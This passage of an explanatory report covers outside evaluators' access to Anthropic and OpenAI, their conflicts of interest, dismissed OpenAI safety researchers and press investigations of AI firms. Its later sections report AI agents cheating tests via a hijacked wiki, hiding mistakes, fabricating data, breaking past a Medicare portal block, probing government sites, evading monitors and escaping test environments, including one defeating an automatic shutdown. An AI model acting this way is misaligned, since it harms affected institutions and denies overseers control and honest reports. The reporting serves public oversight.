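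Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI took a harder line in private and, as recently as October 5, were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

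Both precautions would reduce the risk of leaks, but they would also hamper the evaluation. An employee is likely to speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would be hard on small organisations and, if the companies applied it strictly, could make a comparison like the Frontier Risk Report difficult to repeat.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was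 to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Anthropic denied that the description fitted all of its discussions, and OpenAI described its current position, which may have been different on October 5. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that some evaluators already sign. Such contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose this condition on firms they work with, but it matters more for an evaluator, because the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may also be the best evidence of how dangerous the model is.

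Anthropic's position seems to have softened by October 8, according to one of Reuters' sources. On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's new terms the next day. Reuters had published its story earlier that week, several days after the change its source described. The public record doesn't show why Anthropic changed its position, and the order of events is not evidence that the story caused it.

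### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's announcement divided outside reviewers into three tiers, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
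3. Those in the third have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second tier.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the system, and SecureBio was in the first. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Testing a working relationship before sharing secrets is reasonable, but it gives an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier a reason to avoid upsetting the company while the company can still block its report.

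METR's terms with Anthropic were much better than those it had accepted from OpenAI that summer. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could be as valuable as access to computer systems, since newcomers to a company often don't know which documents to ask for.

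Some things remain off limits to METR, including customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding the first two is fairly routine. Excluding the architecture is a greater loss, because some architectures make it harder to follow a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought. METR could presumably still notice this by testing a model, but would find it harder to tell whether the architecture was the cause.

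Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR does similar work, but it can stay only as long as Anthropic consents, whereas a bank can't ask its regulator to leave.

Even without a veto, Anthropic can remove a lot. For example, it heavily redacted METR's November review. An evaluator with these rights can tell the public that something is wrong, but may not be able to show why it thinks so.

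### The open letter and Accenture's other business

On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and their number later passed 200. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions for an evaluator:

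- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should not have other significant commercial business with those companies.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The signatories also wanted evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

The same day, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's subsidiary Faculty leads the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

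Accenture does not meet the letter's second condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so it stands to earn more if they trust Claude. An alarming finding by Faculty, which Accenture owns, would be bad for that business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out the conflict within weeks. There is no public evidence that the conflict has affected Faculty's findings, and the work was still at an early stage in October.

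Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. The letter doesn't forbid this, provided the payment doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. But a contractor whose current fee is guaranteed may still worry that a critical report will lose it future work. An experiment with polluting factories in India found that auditors reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

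Anthropic acknowledges that direct payment isn't ideal and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. In the meantime, it plans to try several funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The partnership isn't exclusive. Anthropic intends to add other evaluators, and Accenture intends to do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, but if Accenture also sold those clients' products, it would have the same conflict of interest with each of them. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

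Anthropic has a case for using a large consultancy. Accenture knows how businesses use AI and can hire on a scale no nonprofit evaluator can match. Its planned investment averages at least $200 million a year over five years.

### METR's money and personal ties

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update, to pay for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. Its funders include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; charitable foundations such as Pew and Packard; employees of the trading firm Jane Street; and Britain's AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction.

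METR's rule about gifts from employees of AI companies is stricter than it used to be. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. She gave this policy and METR's free access to models as examples of its conflicting incentives.

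METR still accepts free access. It estimated that it used about $400,000 of API credits for the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI also gave it unusually high limits on how fast it could use them. This was a significant gift, but it was less than 1% of what METR had recently raised, and METR could have afforded to pay. It couldn't have bought access to OpenAI's unreleased models or internal transcripts. METR's dependence on companies for this kind of access therefore puts more pressure on it than the payments it refuses would.

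David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent. They point to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. In response, METR said that neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. That addresses one possible conflict, but personal ties can influence even reviewers who take no money from a company. They may find it harder to accuse friends or former colleagues of carelessness than to accuse strangers. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing such conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Disclosure is useful to readers, but it doesn't remove the personal ties.

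METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which doesn't suggest that it goes easy on the company. Sacks could answer that METR's November review supports people who want AI development to slow down, including Amodei. Anyone who suspects METR of bias would at least need to specify whom they think it favors.

Personal ties can also be defended on practical grounds, because few people outside the companies know enough to check their work. Tom's Guide cites an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus specifically on its safety. The figures are rough, but the pool is clearly small, and many of the people in it have worked at a developer or know someone who does. Barnes worked at two. Evaluators also compete for staff with AI companies, whose pay she described as "skyrocketing". If evaluators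 could hire only people with no connection to the industry, they would struggle to find anyone who could spot what was missing from a training record.

This is a good argument for letting evaluators hire former employees of AI companies. It is a much weaker argument for a business partnership like Accenture's, because an evaluator can have expert staff without selling the developer's product. The shortage might also ease if evaluators had a dependable income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", and that the field needs a viable business model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but said he did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

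### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked closely with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up. In July, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for such a slowdown.

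Balesni wrote that during his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. Wang's case involved access to an executive's email inbox, which she said OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She said the IT department had not acted on her request to remove the access, and that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

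The three also sent a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Financial Express reports that they denied mishandling sensitive information or leaking to the press about model designs that are harder to monitor. They said the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI made up its internal policies as it went along. They wrote that Korbak believed he was following those policies when he talked to the evaluators to build trust, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

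OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a public statement on October 9 that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it normally keeps employment matters private.

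OpenAI has not publicly explained what the further breach was, what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or which rules it says they broke. METR, which might know what Korbak had shared with it, declined to comment. Both sides seem to agree that contact with an outside safety organisation contributed to some of the dismissals. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as quoted by thezvi, also said the case involved allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke clear rules or OpenAI punished them for conduct that had been normal until then. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the rules and the messages.

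The dispute matters for outside review whoever is right, because evaluators depend on conversations with staff. An outsider may be allowed to see a record but not know it exists. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned how OpenAI had selected their first transcripts only because they asked. An employee who is afraid of saying too much will tend to answer only the exact question, so the evaluator may never learn what to ask next.

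Balesni said former colleagues were already behaving this way. In a post quoted by CNBC, he wrote that they were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has a grievance against the company, and no one has published a survey of its staff, so it is hard to know how widespread the fear is. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Clear written rules would also protect trade secrets, because staff would know what they must not share.

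Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. Instead, on November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

The November agreements cover specific questions about OpenAI's models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor training and fix problems, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

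In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the four evaluation projects at OpenAI as serious work that falls short of the access Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the projects tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is a large part of what an embedded evaluator is for. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one they agreed on. It describes these as initial assessments and plans a longer one with Transluce in early 2027, so the access may widen.

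Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

Apollo did obtain some useful publication rights. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood accepted for the summer pilot. Transluce's terms are stricter than Apollo's in one respect, since Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

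Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing gossip or one person's misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI block any claim that rests only on an employee's word, such as an account of a meeting that left no written record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

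## What have reporters uncovered, and what followed?

Reporters aren't bound by the terms Apollo accepted for using statements by OpenAI's employees. They set their own standards of proof. Their strongest stories about AI companies have combined an insider's account with documents the company could hardly dispute.

### Reporting methods

Most stories about conduct inside an AI company start with a confidential source, usually a current or former employee. Sources can explain who made a decision and why, but they may have a grievance or know only part of what happened, so reporters ask them for documents. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests. The reporters had seen the messages, so they didn't have to rely on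 the employees' memories.

Public records are useful when a company deals with a government. *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, advises reporters to ask first for basic documents such as contracts, impact assessments and user manuals, and to request technical material later. AI developers are private companies, so freedom of information laws generally cover only what they have sent to public bodies. Court records can reveal more, because a family that sues may file private conversations with a chatbot as evidence.

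Reporters can also compare successive versions of a company's policy to learn what the company changed and whether it changed as much as it claimed. This requires both versions, and in 2025 Meta refused to provide one of them.

Reporters can test a product without an insider. They can send a chatbot the questions a teenager might ask and publish the answers, or gather records from many users. GIJN cites a Bloomberg investigation that used data from Uber and Lyft drivers in New York to document how the companies restricted drivers' pay and locked them out of the apps. The reporters never saw the companies' code. Such tests can't show whether anyone at the company intended what the product does.

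### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had heard rumours for years that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it. She explained in a podcast interview, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper* (McKenzie), that she confirmed them by reviewing emails between departing employees and OpenAI's human resources staff. The most useful emails came from people who had declined to discuss the agreement by phone and asked the company to answer their objections in writing.

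In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on May 17, 2024, Piper (2024) reported that the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees barred them from criticising the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. For many this was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left without signing, confirmed that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum.

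OpenAI did not reply in time for publication. Afterwards a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He apologised and said he had not known about it.

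Vox published a second story on May 22, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, and these gave it broad powers to take equity back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to accept the terms within 60 days or lose their units. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew the company could take equity back. His signature made his apology much less convincing, though it doesn't prove he had read every clause.

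Piper could also use the documents to compare OpenAI's successive threats. One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would have kept equity he had no practical way to sell, while OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

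OpenAI changed its terms the same day, five days after the first story. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from their existing promises unless the promise was mutual. It also began contacting former staff to tell them. Vox wanted a firm commitment on tender offers, but OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

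The reversal seems to have lasted. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 criticised it publicly soon after they left, which the old agreement would have made very expensive. But they may have refused to sign anything, so this isn't conclusive.

OpenAI may also have had other reasons for changing its mind. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, so a quieter revision may already have been under way. The company also faced other problems that month. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling very capable AI, had just resigned. Fortune (2024) lists others, including the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, and news that OpenAI had not given Leike and Sutskever's team the computing power it had promised.

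These troubles may have made executives more eager to end the argument, but they don't explain why OpenAI released former staff from that clause that week. In its statement, the company apologised for "only changing this language now". If a revision was already under way, OpenAI did not mention it when Piper first asked.

OpenAI's staff were probably the story's most important readers. Vox's sources described an uproar inside the company, where anyone with equity could one day face the same choice. Piper told McKenzie that the story would not have spread as it did if OpenAI had threatened only severance pay. Wiblin, who wants more public pressure on AI companies, thinks the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. A story about something that didn't harm employees might have had much less effect.

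### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots could say (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Reuters did not reveal who had supplied the document, but Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

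The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of its sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. A written rule approved by a company's lawyers is much harder to explain away than a bad conversation, which the company can attribute to a software mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, but admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

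Meta said it removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent its questions but before the story appeared, so public anger about the story can't explain the removal. The Journal's earlier reporting may have contributed, but the passages were still in the rules when Reuters asked about them. This change can be credited to a reporter more confidently than any other described here.

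Meta's later changes could have had causes other than the Reuters story. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta would stop its chatbots from discussing romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and would direct teenagers to professional help instead. It would also keep teenagers away from sexualised characters such as "Step Mom". By then Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He wrote to Meta's chief executive on August 15, the day after the Reuters story, to demand documents (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). He cited the new reporting as his reason, so even if Meta was responding to him, Reuters had contributed indirectly.

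It is hard to tell whether the changes lasted. Meta called the new limits for teenagers "interim" and declined to give Reuters the revised rulebook. Outsiders can test the chatbots, but they can't compare the old rules with the new ones.

#### The passages Meta left alone

The same story included other findings that led to no visible change. The rules allowed Meta AI, the company's assistant, to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". It could also write an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a note that the claim was untrue. The rules also permitted images of adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked.

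Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised the other passages the reporters had flagged. The company had no comment on the examples about race, the royal family or violence. Meta may have changed the passages later without saying so, but nobody outside the company can check.

These findings were just as well supported, since they came from the same document, which Meta had confirmed was genuine. But the pressure on the company was different. Hawley's investigation dealt only with chatbots flirting with children, which almost nobody will defend. People disagree much more about what else a chatbot should refuse to write. The Decoder connected the leaked rules with Meta's opposition to what it called "woke AI", so the company may have been permissive on purpose. Evelyn Douek, who studies companies' rules on speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law on what chatbots themselves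 produce was still unsettled. A company can apparently leave a practice unchanged after a well-documented story if it considers the practice defensible and no official asks about it.

### Chatbots, self-harm and the courts

The effect of press coverage is harder to isolate when the evidence comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that summer. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the chatbot gave him links to expert help but also advice and encouragement to end his life. Another suit alleged that chatbots from Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, encouraged a teenager to kill his parents.

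Both companies then added protections. Character.AI added parental controls in December 2024, and OpenAI later introduced new rules for teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The lawsuits probably influenced them more than the reporting did. A company can ignore a reporter's questions, but if it is sued, it has to respond in court and may have to pay damages. A grieving family can also give the court their child's saved conversations, which a reporter cannot get by testing a chatbot.

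Reporters and researchers had drawn attention to the danger before the Raines sued. On August 6, 2025, Global News covered a study in which ChatGPT responded dangerously more than half the time when users sought advice. OpenAI might eventually have acted on such findings without the lawsuit. But the lawsuit and the heavy coverage of it came at the same time, so we can't tell from the order of events how much each contributed to OpenAI's response.

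Meta is a slightly better test because the Raines did not sue it. Its new limits covered romance, which Reuters had exposed, but also suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, which were not among the main findings about its rulebook, so Reuters' story alone can't explain all the changes. Meta may have read about the case against OpenAI and feared being sued next. If so, press coverage helped the lawsuit influence a second company, although Meta could have learned about the case from its lawyers.

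### Who disclosed the agents' misbehaviour in 2026?

After the attack on Hugging Face, reporters looked for other cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. They discovered some of these cases themselves and publicised others that different people had found.

#### The German wiki

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but not that its agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. Outsiders exposed this in early September, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say in its statement what it had known or when it had learned of the incident.

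According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it treated the two cases differently because the Hugging Face attack had breached the security of two companies. It therefore handled the attack through the usual process for security incidents. It saw the wiki as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research. OpenAI added, correctly, that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour, but it could still have told the public about it.

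On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, in which models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet. Mother Jones reports that it also promised to investigate and report misalignment from then on. The wiki story, published nine days earlier, probably helped prompt this. It wasn't the only pressure on the company, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both made public promises about outside scrutiny in the days between. OpenAI published further cases the following week, keeping its new promise at least in the short term.

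#### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

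OpenAI was the first to find the breach and reported it privately. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on September 24, before OpenAI or any reporter had. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as expressing "extreme concern" to Altman and complaining about how long the company had taken to tell the government.

Reporters and politicians then established how the warning had travelled. ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, obtained OpenAI's email. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the main events:

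| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| September 10, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes cybersecurity tips from the public |
| September 11, 2.12pm | Government staff notice the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
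| September 24 | Albanese announces it |

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* shows that the email opened by notifying the agency of a "security vulnerability" in its service. The email then said that an OpenAI model had exploited the flaw, but staff sorting through tips could easily have taken it for a routine report. The documents are also awkward for the government. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the incident before sending the email, but officials then took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Some officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

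OpenAI later apologised more fully, accepting that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It disclosed further incidents, including one in which a model had probed a database of wildfires in New South Wales. Albanese's complaint to Altman is enough to explain the apology, even without press coverage. The government set up a taskforce and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

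Albanese had his own reasons for speaking when he did, as he was in New York to urge the United Nations to restrain AI. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reported that journalists asked the opposition's deputy leader about the timing, but she was reluctant to comment. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, described the breach's impact as "relatively minor". Officials may be as selective as companies in what they reveal about an incident, so reporters have good reason to seek the underlying emails.

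#### American government websites

The day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its models might have affected, but it didn't name the American agencies. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg then reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the sites included those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI later confirmed this.

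The New York Times found a more serious case with help from Transluce, which had found traces on the open web of agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) describes one rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to hack the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found similar activity aimed at the Justice Department and several state governments, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

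The sources agree on most of the facts, which are less dramatic than some of the headlines. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that the agents used login details they found online to access Census data that was already public. OpenAI found no use of SEC accounts or access to private SEC information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research.

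Reporters still added something important by naming the agencies, because the public can't tell whom to question from a notice about dozens of unnamed organisations. Once the Times and Bloomberg published the names, other reporters could ask the Education Department what it had found, and it answered within a day.

#### How many incidents?

In *Scoop*, an Axios article published on September 26, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources told her that outside evaluators would consider the models' behaviour in these incidents problematic. For example, the models had evaded their safeguards or monitors, or tried to leave their test environments. Nobody had published a figure this large before.

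The number combines successful attempts with failed ones, and some took place in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mills's sources said most were not known to have caused any harm outside the company. They also said developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour can produce a large count. In one set of Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment 1.5% of the time. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents, but Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task without escaping.

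The count is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, but better evidence of how much the companies still had to sort through and how little of it the public had seen.

OpenAI paused training on its most capable models because of an incident six days before Mills's story. On September 20, a research model bypassed OpenAI's network filters and contacted a chatbot on the public internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. Training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Many outlets reported the pause and the story together, so readers could easily have concluded that the story caused the pause.

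#### Warnings from staff

Unlike most reporting on agents, Frenkel and colleagues' September 29 story was about people's decisions. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had told OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

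Frenkel and colleagues also interviewed outsiders who had found security flaws. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, found a way into OpenAI's systems and could have read employees' messages. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. The report made little progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly.

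OpenAI told the Times that it took security concerns seriously and needed to move faster. It said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. It had announced much of this before the story appeared, so the story can't be credited with those changes. The training pause began the week before, and on September 28 the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI had also already fixed the flaw that Objective-See reported.

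In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) changed the public explanation for the summer's incidents. It reported that some staff had been raising concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which makes it harder to see the ignored emails as an isolated lapse by managers facing a deadline. Only insiders could provide this information, because METR's agreement with OpenAI had prevented METR from examining how well the company responded to warnings.

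#### Who found each incident, and who announced it?

Evaluators also found incidents. OpenAI has described two that happened while outsiders were testing its models in July. Britain's AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, told OpenAI that a faulty set-up had let models reach the public internet.

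| Incident | Who found it | Who first told the public |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Outsiders; OpenAI has not said when it first knew | Outsiders |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister |
| Census Bureau and SEC websites | OpenAI | OpenAI in general terms; reporters named the agencies |
| Attempted hack of the Education Department | Transluce | The New York Times, citing Transluce |
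| Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation | OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers | Axios |
| Incidents during tests by AISI and Irregular | The evaluators | OpenAI |

Reporters were rarely the first to discover that an agent had misbehaved, because the evidence is mostly in companies' logs or in technical traces that few journalists know how to find. They did better at learning what companies had not disclosed and who had known about it.

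### How reporters and evaluators use each other's work

Evaluators and companies write long technical reports that few people would read if journalists didn't cover them. When OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, Fortune (2026) summarised the main findings and what the company had left out. Fortune reported that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22% of the test. This helped to explain the agents' motives by showing that they had mostly been asking for help with problems they couldn't solve.

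Reporters also need technical work to understand what their sources tell them. Mills used Anthropic's own system card to show how a low rate of misbehaviour could produce many incidents. In their article on security, Frenkel and colleagues cited an independent group of engineers and researchers who had found that OpenAI's agents tried to message Anthropic's Claude during the Hugging Face incident.

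Evaluators gain publicity and, sometimes, bargaining power in return. Transluce told OpenAI what it had found on the open web, but the Times story brought the findings to people who would never have read a small research group's report. Transluce needed no access agreement for this work, so OpenAI couldn't have asked it to redact anything.

Journalists can also publish what evaluators are reluctant to say about their own position. For example, Reuters' story about evaluators' contracts let the public compare what Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking in private with what the companies had promised.

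Leaks can also affect evaluators' future powers. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately became public. According to Wiblin, it would have stopped American states from requiring AI companies to undergo independent evaluations. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part so that states could set standards for evaluators. Wiblin's main demand was that states be able to halt the training of a dangerous model, which Anthropic did not offer. Wiblin openly opposes the draft, but the concession he describes is specific, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic would have made it if the text had stayed private.

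Leaks to the press can also make evaluators' work harder. Wiblin cites Wall Street Journal reporting that suggests OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers arose from an investigation into leaks. The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. A company looking for a reporter's source will naturally examine the employees who talk most to outsiders, and some of them, such as Tomek Korbak, talk to outsiders because it is their job.

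## What do reporters depend on, and what weakens their work?

To investigate an AI company, reporters need employees who can safely talk to them, documents that support those employees' accounts, technical help, and a way to test the company's products. None of these is guaranteed. A company can dismiss employees who talk and close the accounts of people who test its chatbots. Many newsrooms also have financial ties to the AI industry or its critics, which gives readers a reason to doubt their coverage.

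### Why staff hesitate to talk

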